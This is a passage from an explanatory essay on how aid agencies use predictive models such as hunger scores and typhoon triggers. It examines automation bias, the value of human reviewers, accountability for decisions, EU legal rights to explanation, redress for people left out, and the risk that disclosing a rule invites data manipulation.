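| The same reviewer with a worse model | 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| A reviewer who overrides 5% of cases at random | 100 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

The reviewer who slightly worsens a good model's predictions greatly improves a bad model's, because there are more errors to find and fewer right answers to spoil. The random reviewer is the worst case in a closed district, where someone with no information feels obliged to disagree now and then. Green cites official guidance warning that if staff agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat its decisions as fully automated, which gives staff a reason to override the model even when they know nothing about a district.

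Counting errors gives them all equal weight, though they seldom do equal harm. Suppose each of the 40 corrections catches a crisis the model had missed, and each of the 45 mistaken overrides sends a shipment nobody needed. With the earlier figures, where a $2 million shipment prevents $8 million of losses, the corrections save 40 × $6 million = $240 million and the mistakes waste 45 × $2 million = $90 million. The review is well worth having, even though it increased the number of errors. If the mistakes instead cancelled needed shipments and the corrections only stopped needless ones, the review would lose $270 million to save $80 million. An agency therefore needs to know whether its reviewers tend to send needless shipments or cancel needed ones.

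### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is the best-known reason that reviewers miss errors. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on a wrong recommendation. Cummings recounts a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. Of 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect automated advice, although they could have checked the gauges, which contradicted it. Green reports that in a later trial in London, police officers believed the matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct.

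The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. An approval screen for hunger scores could easily discourage corrections in the same way if agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a written justification and a call to headquarters.

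These experiments may exaggerate the danger among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave tasks to online workers who had no stake or expertise in them and who earn more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and other studies of experts in their own field that did find a bias found a much weaker one. A food security analyst with ten years' experience in a region has more reason to check a score than an online worker predicting whether a stranger will reoffend.

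Even experts can be misled by AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. Training may help, but the evidence is uncertain. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Both groups had to identify a military target in an imaginary scenario with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training seemed to make them more likely to use the advice appropriately, but the two groups were surveyed separately, and cadets differ from the public in much more than training. Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to check the machine.

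Many people also make the opposite mistake and ignore an algorithm they have seen fail, even where it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and Green reports that they tended to be harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same score. In the same aid agency office, a new analyst might approve every ranking while a colleague who remembers last year's false alarm rejects every warning about the herding districts.

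### Whether explanations help reviewers

Green found little evidence that showing reviewers why the model gave its score improves their decisions. In several experiments, explanations didn't help people use predictions better, and in some they made people trust wrong predictions more. One study found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its serious mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to read.

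Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a larger body of evidence, and their results were less discouraging. Neither explaining the system's answers nor showing how confident it was made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. An average over so many tasks could hide some explanations that helped and others that misled. In the experiment with reasoning puzzles described earlier, people relied more on answers given without explanations, which suggests that explanations can sometimes reduce overreliance.

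An explanation seems most likely to help when it leads the reviewer to a fact that someone can check. For example, an analyst who sees the grain price in the north's SHAP chart can call a trader to confirm it. If the market has closed and the trader has fled, the analyst has only a plausible explanation that can't be checked, which may make the score more convincing without making it more likely to be right.

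### When people and models do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues also tested the common assumption that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. They reviewed experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured the person, the AI system and the combination separately. Across different tasks, the combination did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by an average of 0.23 than whichever of the two was better on its own.

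The average conceals a large difference. Where people were more accurate than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI system was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own by 0.54. The researchers illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
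| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also know when to trust their own judgement. The participants who could identify birds recognised the AI system's mistakes, while those who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one had no good way to decide when to overrule it.

A reviewer of hunger predictions may therefore do more harm than good where the model is more accurate than the reviewer. That is most likely in a routine case, such as a district in a long war that has been in phase 3 for years. A reviewer can help more in predicting which district is about to reach phase 4, which the models in the 80-country study could not do reliably. But the researchers in the experiments could tell whether the person or the model was more accurate only because they knew the right answers. An agency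 doesn't have those answers for a closed district, so it doesn't know whether its situation resembles the hotel-review task or the bird task.

Expert panels make mistakes too, as the undercounting by IPC committees showed, so we can't use a person's confidence to judge whether they or the machine is right. Studies of people who successfully corrected a machine are more useful because they show what those people had available to them.

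#### Analysts in Myanmar and Palestine

Some of the most direct evidence from aid work comes from Data Friendly Space, the non-profit that helped run the surveys of AI use described earlier. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Mahanta and Johnson describe its GANNET SituationHub, which uses a language model to write crisis overviews from multiple sources. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system took in government propaganda that looked like ordinary crisis reporting. Staff at the Myanmar Information Management Unit, which supplies data to aid organisations, noticed the propaganda during a manual review, and Data Friendly Space removed it from the analysis.

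In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the system repeatedly treated Gaza and the West Bank as one area, which made conditions in Gaza look less severe than they were and misrepresented needs in the West Bank. Staff had it reconfigured to report on each governorate separately. In another case, the system cited a UNICEF appeal but took the information from a similar document about Cameroon.

Reviewers could catch these errors because the output was text about places they knew. Someone who knows Myanmar may recognise a propaganda outlet, and anyone can see that a report about Cameroon is in the wrong file. But an analyst who sees a hunger score of 0.80 for the northern district has no comparable way of noticing that it should have been 0.60.

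Mahanta and Johnson present the organisation's account of its own product, and they don't report how many errors the reviewers missed or how often they removed something correct. They do acknowledge some weaknesses. The propaganda had entered the system's output before anyone noticed, and they warn that reviewers who don't understand a system can become "passive validators". They also argue that oversight becomes less accurate when an organisation discourages staff from disagreeing with an algorithm.

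#### Call screeners in Pennsylvania

A fault in a child protection system provided a rare test of whether professionals notice wrong scores in real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. The county later discovered that the program had been miscalculating some inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores for reports from the program's first 17 months and compared them with the scores staff saw.

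The staff's decisions followed the program's scores more closely after it was introduced, although the share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Visits to the families supported these choices. Among the investigated reports in that range, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to the family receiving services, compared with 15% of the others.

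The staff were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. The program labelled the riskiest reports "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. They investigated 66% of all the reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. So they did distinguish between the two groups, but still investigated more than half of the families the program had wrongly flagged. (Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since the corrected score is also only a prediction.)

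De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well mainly because they had other information. They had heard the call, which the program had not used, and could look up the family's records, where the faulty zeros didn't appear. They also had time to look and had learned the job before the program existed. The researchers couldn't test how much each of these factors mattered, and they leave open whether explanations would have helped. Staff who saw a summary of the program's inputs might have discovered the fault, or they might have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the records.

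The fault closely resembles the zeros that hide attacks in a besieged district, but an aid worker reviewing that district's score has no caller on the line and no second database to check. The staff's earlier training may also be hard to reproduce. After a few years, an agency that replaces its analysts with a map will have reviewers who have never assessed a district without one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists this loss of skill among the known side effects of automation, along with overreliance and a weaker grasp of what is going on.

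#### River forecasters

The American river study mentioned earlier, in which a regional forecast centre generally did better than machine-learning models, is also evidence for the value of human judgement. Forecasters at the centre, which covers California and Nevada, adjust the results of a conventional river model. According to Eos, Tran and colleagues compared forecasts for 50 places from 2012 to 2022, made one to 96 hours ahead. The centre's lead was clearest in the longer-range forecasts, and the researchers attribute it to the forecasters' ability to recognise model errors and allow for poor data. In some tests, the researchers gave the machine-learning models an advantage by supplying the rainfall that actually occurred, while the forecasters had to work from imperfect weather forecasts.

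Accounts of the study differ slightly. Eos reports that machine learning could outperform the forecasters at very short lead times, whereas *The value of forecasters-in-the-loop in real-time flood forecasting*, a summary on a disaster prevention website, reports that the forecasters did better at every lead time tested.

*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* (McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found almost the reverse pattern when it compared a neural network with official forecasts by experts at the US National Weather Service. The experts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the network was significantly better after that. The network could update its estimate of conditions in the river basin from recent measurements, which may be part of the reason it did better than the models in the California study.

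Both comparisons set a conventional model with forecasters against a different model without them, so some of the difference comes from the models. To measure what the forecasters contributed, researchers would have to compare the conventional model's results before and after the forecasters adjusted them.

River forecasters also find out quickly whether their corrections were right, which hunger analysts rarely do. If a forecaster raises the predicted peak on Tuesday, the gauge shows on Wednesday whether that was right, and after hundreds of such corrections the forecaster knows which ones to trust. An analyst who overrides a hunger score for a closed district may never learn whether the change was correct.

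### Who takes the blame

People who work through a machine may not feel that they answer for the decision, which weakens the case for keeping a reviewer who catches few errors just so that someone is accountable. Cummings calls this effect a moral buffer. The computer distances people from the results of their actions, and they come to feel that the machine is in charge. One comparison is with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks, which the participants didn't know were fake. When they could see the victim, 70% refused to go on, compared with 35% when they couldn't. Cummings was writing mainly about weapons, but a head of operations who sees the southern district only as an orange patch on a map is at a similar distance from the people there.

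An experiment suggests that feeling responsible depends on having a choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch videos of a delivery drone and choose what it should do in ten emergencies. A simulated AI system blocked up to five of six possible actions as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose. People with two options felt as responsible for the crash as people with six. Those with only one felt less responsible than the other groups, but did not hold the developer any more responsible.

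Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. The head of operations also faces a pseudo-choice if the only alternative to approving the ranking is to leave the food in the warehouse until the rains close the roads. In the experiment, people made better decisions only when the system left them a single action, which is awkward for anyone who wants both safety and responsibility.

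People can also blame a human operator for an error when the operator had only limited control over the automated system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this a "moral crumple zone". EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

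Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers for a poor investigation, and the chief had the detective disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The investigation may well have been careless, but a more careful detective would still have been using a tool that was nearly always wrong.

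The field coordinator in the convoy case is in a similar position. The coordinator didn't choose the model, can't see its inputs and may have had ten minutes to approve the list, but will have to face the southern elders. The agency's leaders can praise the model's accuracy to donors and, if the convoy goes to the wrong place, blame the coordinator who signed the list.

Green proposes shifting responsibility to the leaders of the government agency that uses the algorithm. Before using it for important decisions, they would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that any human review they rely on works. The public would have to be able to examine and approve the justification. An aid organisation has no electorate, and in a new emergency it may have no time for a public process. It could still write such a justification for each model in advance, naming the people who chose the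 model and set the cutoff. Those people would then be responsible for the quality of the ranking, and the coordinator would be responsible for handling it carelessly.

Accountability can also make reviewers more careful. Cummings cites an experiment from 2000 in which people who had to justify their performance in a flight simulator showed less automation bias and did better overall. The agency should probably ask reviewers to justify how they reached a decision, whether or not they agreed with the model. Asking for reasons only when they disagree would again penalize them for rejecting the model's prediction.

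### Designs that do better

An agency can ask its analyst to rank the two districts before seeing the model's ranking, because people who see a number first tend to start from it and adjust too little, even if they mean to think for themselves. This is one of several methods, called cognitive forcing functions, that researchers have developed to make people think before they accept an AI system's advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes them as a response to overreliance, but objects that they focus on the person using the system, though the people affected by the decision matter too.

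Judging first also makes agreement informative. Suppose that, when two districts differ in hunger, the model correctly identifies the hungrier one 80% of the time and the analyst 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| Result | How often | Chance that the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% | 0.56 / 0.62 = 90% |
| They disagree | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% | 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% |

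If an analyst who has not seen the model's ranking agrees with it, the agency can be considerably more confident than it would be with the model alone. If they disagree, the model is still more likely to be right, but the agency has good reason to spend two days telephoning before the trucks leave. An analyst who sees the ranking first and copies it will always agree, so the agreement adds no information and the model will still be right only 80% of the time.

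The calculation fails if the analyst uses the same data as the model. If both rely on a mistyped grain price, both will put the north first, and their agreement will mean little. Analysts should therefore record their evidence along with their ranking, so that someone can see whether the evidence came from a phone call or from the model's inputs. If the agency dates and files both the analyst's and the model's rankings before anyone knows the outcome, it can also find out later which was more often right.

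Another design sends reviewers only the cases where they have information the model lacks. Suppose they have such information about 200 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example, and the model is wrong in 20 of those. If the information is good, they might correct 15 of the 20 errors and wrongly override 5 of the 180 right answers. Total errors would fall from 100 to 90, whereas reviewing every case raised them to 105. Reviewers would also have five times as long for each case.

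Little direct evidence supports dividing the work like this. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The combination did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but with so few results, the true effect could be anywhere from a substantial loss to a large gain.

Mahanta and Johnson instead recommend sorting cases by their consequences, with light checks on background information and a thorough review of anything that decides where aid goes. This is sensible because it directs an agency's extra effort to where it would be most valuable. But reviewers may know nothing about a case with enormous consequences. The agency should then gather information before it asks anyone to review the score, for example by paying someone to interview people arriving from the district.

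Reviewers also do better with a specific question than with a request for approval. They tend to say yes when asked "Do you accept this ranking?" An analyst is more likely to discover missing data if they see the dates of the last price report and the last recorded attack in each district, and have to answer whether the phone network there is working. They can do this without knowing how hungry people are. Such a check would have exposed the false zeros in the besieged district and might have revealed the faulty database in Pennsylvania sooner.

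An agency can test its reviewers as well as its model. It could add old cases with known outcomes to the reviewers' workload unannounced, including some with deliberately corrupted scores, and count how many errors they catch and how many right answers they reject. If fewer than half of their overrides are right, the agency should either change the process or stop asking for overrides. It should not stop if the errors the reviewers catch are much more serious than the ones they add. These tests can only use districts where somebody measured the outcome, so good results would not prove that reviewers can correct a score for a district under siege.

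Sending reviewers only the cases they know about has a similar limit. Reviewers know least about the closed districts, where the model is also most likely to be wrong in untested ways, so most of those districts' scores would go unreviewed. An agency that adopts this design should say so openly. If the head of operations has spoken to nobody from either district, a signature on the convoy order establishes who is accountable for the decision, but the agency shouldn't tell donors that a person has checked the ranking.

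## What is owed to the people affected

A name on the convoy order is of little use to the southern elders unless they can question that person and get a mistake corrected. *The Changing Face of Accountability in Humanitarianism* (van den Homberg, Gevaert and Georgiadou, 2020) uses a definition of accountability from political science, in which one party must explain and justify its conduct, another can question and judge it, and the first may face consequences. By this definition, the head of operations is accountable to a donor who can withdraw funding, but barely accountable to the elders, who have no such power. An agency could make the head of operations more accountable to the elders without learning anything more about how its model works.

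### What someone left out can ask for

A family or district that gets no aid may want a reason, a correction or a remedy. Most of the questions it might ask concern the rule, the data or the people in charge, so an agency with an opaque model can still answer them.

| Question | What the agency needs to answer it | Must anyone explain the model? |
|---|---|---|
| What was the rule, and who chose it? | A published rule with a name on it | No |
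| Did you follow it? | The dated prediction and the cutoff | No |
| Are your facts about us right? | The inputs for that family or district | No |
| Would the right facts have changed the result? | A copy of the model that someone can rerun | No |
| Why do those facts produce that score? | A faithful account of the calculation | Yes |
| Does the model keep failing people like us? | Results for each group | Only if nobody has recorded outcomes |
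| Will you put it right? | Staff with authority, and food or money in reserve | No |

The elders may care most about why the facts produced that score, and staff at a complaints desk can't tell them. They may care less about the explanation once the agency has corrected a wrong figure and sent food. But people can't correct a record they don't know about, so the agency has to publish at least a list of the model's inputs and their sources.

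### The Philippine typhoon trigger

The Philippine Red Cross has used predictions to release typhoon aid since 2019. The money comes from an emergency fund of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) that usually pays only after a disaster. According to PreventionWeb's *Philippines* (2019), the aid plan originally started if a model predicted, 72 hours before landfall, that wind would totally damage more than 10% of houses in more than three municipalities.

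The model came from 510, a data team at the Netherlands Red Cross. According to van den Homberg and colleagues, 510 trained it on 27 past typhoons, using about 40 inputs, including wind speed, rainfall, slope, roof material and poverty. The model selected municipalities, and local committees then selected families. The developers preferred a version that raised false alarms over one that missed damage. Where they lacked data, they used proxies. For example, they estimated the size of informal settlements by counting households that lived rent-free on a plot.

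Several bodies could hold the scheme's designers to account. The German Red Cross contracted 510, which published its code and submitted the model to peer review by the Centre for Humanitarian Data. A validation committee from the Red Cross movement could reject the whole plan, and regularly asked whether a simpler rule would be enough. After each activation, the German and Philippine Red Cross had to send this committee a revised plan that assessed how well the trigger had worked. Donors, such as the German foreign ministry, asked for evaluations.

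People in the typhoon's path had much less power. Van den Homberg and colleagues found no explicit accountability to them while the plan was being written. Residents helped choose the early actions through focus groups and simulations, and evaluators later asked communities for feedback. The plan also favours actions that are useful even if the storm turns away. The consultation was valuable, but it didn't give towns a way to contest the result if the model didn't select them.

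So many organisations shaped the model that it is hard to say who should answer for what, which the researchers call a "many hands" problem. They knew of only one case in which affected people had complained. After Typhoon Haiyan, evaluators found that the authorities had not explained clearly enough what a storm surge would mean for the city of Tacloban. A better explanation of an algorithm would not have helped, because the complaint was about a warning that people couldn't understand.

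A town could have corrected a mistake in the trigger without an explanation of how the model combines its 40 inputs. The 2020 model used the same housing data for every typhoon, so a town that had rebuilt in lighter materials after one storm might still appear with its old roofs. Suppose the model forecasts that 9% of houses there will be destroyed, which is below the cutoff. The mayor sends evidence of the new roofs, 510 enters the right figures, and the forecast rises to 12%, which is above the cutoff.

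Publishing a rule also lets outsiders check whether the agency followed it. IFRC's *Philippines Typhoon Paeng EAP Early Action Update* reports that the forecast for a typhoon in October 2022 reached the trigger with projected damage of "up to 10 per cent" in different municipalities. The fund also made an exception and paid with only 56 hours left. The flexibility probably helped people, but the 2019 rule required more than 10%. A town that had missed out earlier could reasonably ask whether the cutoff had changed or somebody had relaxed it. According to IFRC, participants in a workshop after that typhoon said the trigger was too high.

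The current plan, approved in September 2024, relies less on the model. When the Philippine Red Cross activated it in November 2025, IFRC cited the national weather agency's forecast, 72 hours before landfall, of 185 km/h winds over parts of Luzon. Anyone who heard the weather bulletin could check that reason. Under the IFRC plan, staff then choose municipalities using 510's damage forecast, road access, local Red Cross branches' capacity, volunteer availability and lists of families registered in advance.

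A family may miss out on aid because its local branch had too few volunteers, or because nobody had registered it before the storm. A SHAP chart would explain the damage forecast in detail, but the forecast didn't decide that family's case. According to IFRC (2026), the 2025 activation reached 880 people at a cost of about 20,700 Swiss francs, so most families who ask why they got nothing will need an explanation of the programme's limited capacity.

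The Philippine Red Cross has also begun to examine cases in which it did not act. Its February 2025 review covered the previous year's "non-activations" as well as its activations, according to IFRC. This is useful because people in places where a plan never started are unlikely to know there was a decision to complain about.

### What European law requires

European law gives people some of the rights that the Philippine scheme lacked, though mainly for decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest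 the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The credit company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it disclosed even suggested that her credit was good.

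The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied, in a form she could understand. The system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

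An agency can give that kind of answer even for an opaque model, by rerunning it with different inputs. In the three-term score, the south was 0.4 behind the north, and each unit of grain price adds 0.5. The agency could therefore tell the elders that their district would have come first if its grain price had been more than 0.8 units higher. This answer is limited because many other changes might also have reversed the ranking, and the agency chooses which to report.

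Under the judgment, a person can also check whether their personal data are accurate without an explanation of the system's logic, because that right comes from a different part of the GDPR's rules on access. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't simply exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

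A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs off on it. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling in which the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision because another company "draws strongly" on such scores in deciding whether to offer contracts. By the same reasoning, a European charity that used scores to select families for cash aid and had an officer approve the list might still owe those families the protections of Article 22.

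The Dutch SyRI case shows that people can challenge a whole system instead of one decision. Municipalities used SyRI to predict which people on benefits were likely to commit fraud. A coalition of civil society groups sued the government, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague banned the system for breaching the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges pointed to the risk of discrimination and stigma in the poor urban areas where it was used. They were reviewing the law behind SyRI, so the case did not depend on explaining anyone's score.

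The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems that it lists as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits. Organisations using such a system will have to oversee it and tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them. People seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask what role the system played and what the main reasons for the decision were.

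These duties are not yet in force for such systems. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only systems on the high-risk list, so it will probably have little effect before then. Even after that date, the Act's rules on benefits may not cover a charity's own aid programme in another country.

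### Areas and immunities

These laws would give the southern elders little help. The GDPR protects information about identifiable people, and a district's rainfall and grain prices don't identify anyone. A ranking of districts is also not a decision about an individual, even if everyone in the losing district goes hungry because of it.

The original Philippine scheme would probably have escaped Article 22 at both stages, even if the GDPR had applied to it. The article covers solely automated decisions about individuals, whereas the model chose municipalities and human committees chose the people within them. Yet no committee considered families in a municipality that the model had rejected.

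UN agencies present a different problem, because most courts can't hear a case against them. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from legal process unless it waives it. There is good reason for this immunity, since a government that wanted to stop food reaching rebel territory could otherwise sue the UN in its own courts. The convention also requires the UN to provide some other way of settling private disputes, but people can't easily force it to. When Haitians sued over a cholera epidemic linked to UN peacekeepers, American courts upheld the UN's immunity and dismissed the case.

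The UN's humanitarian coordination office has had its own typhoon plan in the Philippines since 2021, and UNDRR's *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines* reports that it uses the same 510 model as the Red Cross. A wrong figure for roofs could therefore deprive a town of help from both organisations, and the town could not realistically take the UN to court over the error.

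Ethical codes fill some of these gaps in principle. *The Signal Code* (Campo, Howarth and colleagues, 2018) argues that people's rights over data extend to aggregate data that include their information, and that whole populations should be reasonably informed about how organisations use data. It also includes rights to correction of false data and redress for harm. The code covers groups as well as individuals, but the elders would have to rely on the agency's willingness to follow it.

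### What the ICRC handbook asks for

The third edition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) data protection handbook recommends, in its chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (Marelli, 2024), that a person always check and validate an AI output that prioritizes one region or group over others. That person needs the authority to reject the output, and should be able to examine all the facts afresh and decide without considering it. Such an independent examination is seldom possible in a closed district.

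Marelli also wants agencies to tell people when a machine makes decisions about them, explain the logic and likely consequences, and let them object. Agencies should have complaint procedures through which people can get their data corrected or deleted. These rights have limits. For example, an agency that processes data in the public interest may not have to let individuals opt out.

Two of Marelli's proposals suit predictions about areas particularly well because they don't require identifying each person affected. One is a public register describing the most influential systems. The other is to inform representatives of the groups that a system could affect, and the southern elders are an obvious example. If nobody can explain a model, Marelli advises telling people what remains unknown, which the agency could do at one meeting.

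Plain warnings don't always work, though. In the Philippines, van den Homberg and colleagues found that decision-makers treated the damage maps as exact forecasts, even though the accompanying text explained the uncertainty. An agency that informs the elders should ask them afterwards what they think the ranking means.

### What agencies do in practice

Aid organisations appear to have written far more rules about handling data than about compensating people when something goes wrong. Researchers who support explicability searched the websites of 21 international and local organisations for policies on redress for harm caused by digital technology. In 2021 they reported finding plenty of guidelines on data collection and privacy but no official policies on redress. The search could have missed internal policies, and organisations may have written new ones since.

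More recent interviews, with 12 practitioners in February and March 2026, suggest that the problem persists. In *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska report that several interviewees said even the staff who operated digital systems could not explain how the systems processed data or what safeguards protected it. If the staff don't know this, they can't tell a family which record to challenge.

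The interviewees also described hotlines and complaint boxes that were designed for problems such as late deliveries. Staff who wanted to correct or delete a person's data often couldn't, because local data collectors had no access to the central database. This problem doesn't depend on the type of model, so an agency could adopt a readable one and still leave a family's wrong address in place for years.

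In one case from Ukraine, people who were refused international aid automatically became ineligible for national support. They could not appeal or have their details removed from the international database. A dozen interviews can't establish how common such cases are, and the interviewees were practitioners rather than recipients of aid. But practitioners have little obvious reason to exaggerate their colleagues' ignorance, and Maubert et al. note that competition for funding discourages charities from admitting digital failures.

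### Redress without waiting for explanations

The researchers who searched the 21 websites argue that redress should not depend on progress in explaining AI, because each organisation could set it up now if its leaders wanted to. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026) goes further and argues that AI outputs should not determine access to aid unless people have a meaningful appeal and staff have clear authority to reverse the decision. Reviewers would also need records of the system's inputs and outputs.

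Requiring a way to appeal is sound for household scores, where a family can point out a mistake and an officer can add the family to the list. The requirement is harder to meet for a district under siege, where an agency can't open an office and the phone network may be down. The agency could take complaints from refugees and relatives abroad, but some people would have no way to appeal, whether a model or a committee had ranked the districts.

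Appeals also have to be decided in time to matter. A decision made after the typhoon or the rains comes too late to strengthen a roof or reroute a convoy. An agency should therefore let towns check their data before the storm season, when a correction can still change the result. Afterwards, it can send relief to people it wrongly left out and correct the record for next time.

An agency that offers quick appeals needs to hold back some aid for the people who win them. Suppose it has 1,000 kits for strengthening roofs and reserves 50. If 200 families appeal in time and one in five wins, it needs 40 of the reserved kits. The reserve makes 50 other families wait, and some kits may stay in the warehouse until the storm has passed. But without a reserve, the agency can help a family that wins its appeal only by taking a kit from another family.

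The people who fare worst under a model may not be the ones who complain. Van den Homberg and colleagues point out that people with no digital footprint can be missing from an algorithm's data without knowing it, and so can't hold anyone to account. If an agency gets 90 complaints from a town with a Red Cross office and none from the hills, it should send someone to the hills to check whether people there were missed.

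Accountability can also make organisations too cautious. According to van den Homberg and colleagues, Philippine government agencies were reluctant to act on forecasts partly because they would have to answer publicly for what went wrong. The Red Cross plan reduces this pressure by letting the national society keep the money if it acts and the disaster doesn't happen. An agency that wants early action should hold its staff responsible for following a sensible rule and avoid punishing them for every false alarm.

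### When disclosure invites cheating

Marelli warns that transparency could help malicious actors get around a system and distort its results. The kind of answer the EU court recommended for the credit customer would give them the information they need. If the agency announces that the south would have come first had its grain price been 0.8 units higher, an official there knows how much to add to the price in next month's report.

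The risk of manipulation depends on who supplies the data. The Philippine Red Cross can safely publish its 185 km/h wind-speed trigger because nobody in Luzon can change how strong a typhoon is. Data on roof materials is harder to protect because a local official could exaggerate the number of weak roofs when updating the records. Grain prices and reports of attacks are riskier still if an armed group controls the traders or the roads.

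Even a rule about weather damage can be manipulated if people can choose the forecaster. A 2019 policy in the Philippines lets local governments spend emergency money before a disaster if they can predict that it will affect at least 15% of their population. As of 2020, nobody had settled who should make the prediction or how, so a mayor with a forecast of 13% would have had an incentive to look for a forecaster who predicted a higher figure.

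Secrecy is an imperfect defence because an armed group that watches where trucks go after each month's price reports may work out much of the rule, while the families it taxes learn nothing. Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. If the agency had not disclosed that it entered zero wherever it had no reports of attacks, people from the besieged district could not have told it that the zeros were wrong.

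The agency can publish what the model predicts, which inputs it uses, where they come from, who chose the cutoff and how to complain. It should probably keep confidential exactly how much an easily falsified input affects the prediction, but show this to an independent reviewer who can examine complaints. This would resemble the EU court's solution for trade secrets, except that the agency would have to appoint the reviewer and give up some control over the result. Checking suspicious prices with a second trader would also make cheating harder, whether or not the rule was public.

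Most of the information people need to seek redress doesn't help anyone cheat. An armed group can't redirect the convoy by learning the number of a complaints line or the name of the officer who can change a decision. Some families will lie in their appeals, so the agency will have to inspect some roofs before it hands out the spare kits.
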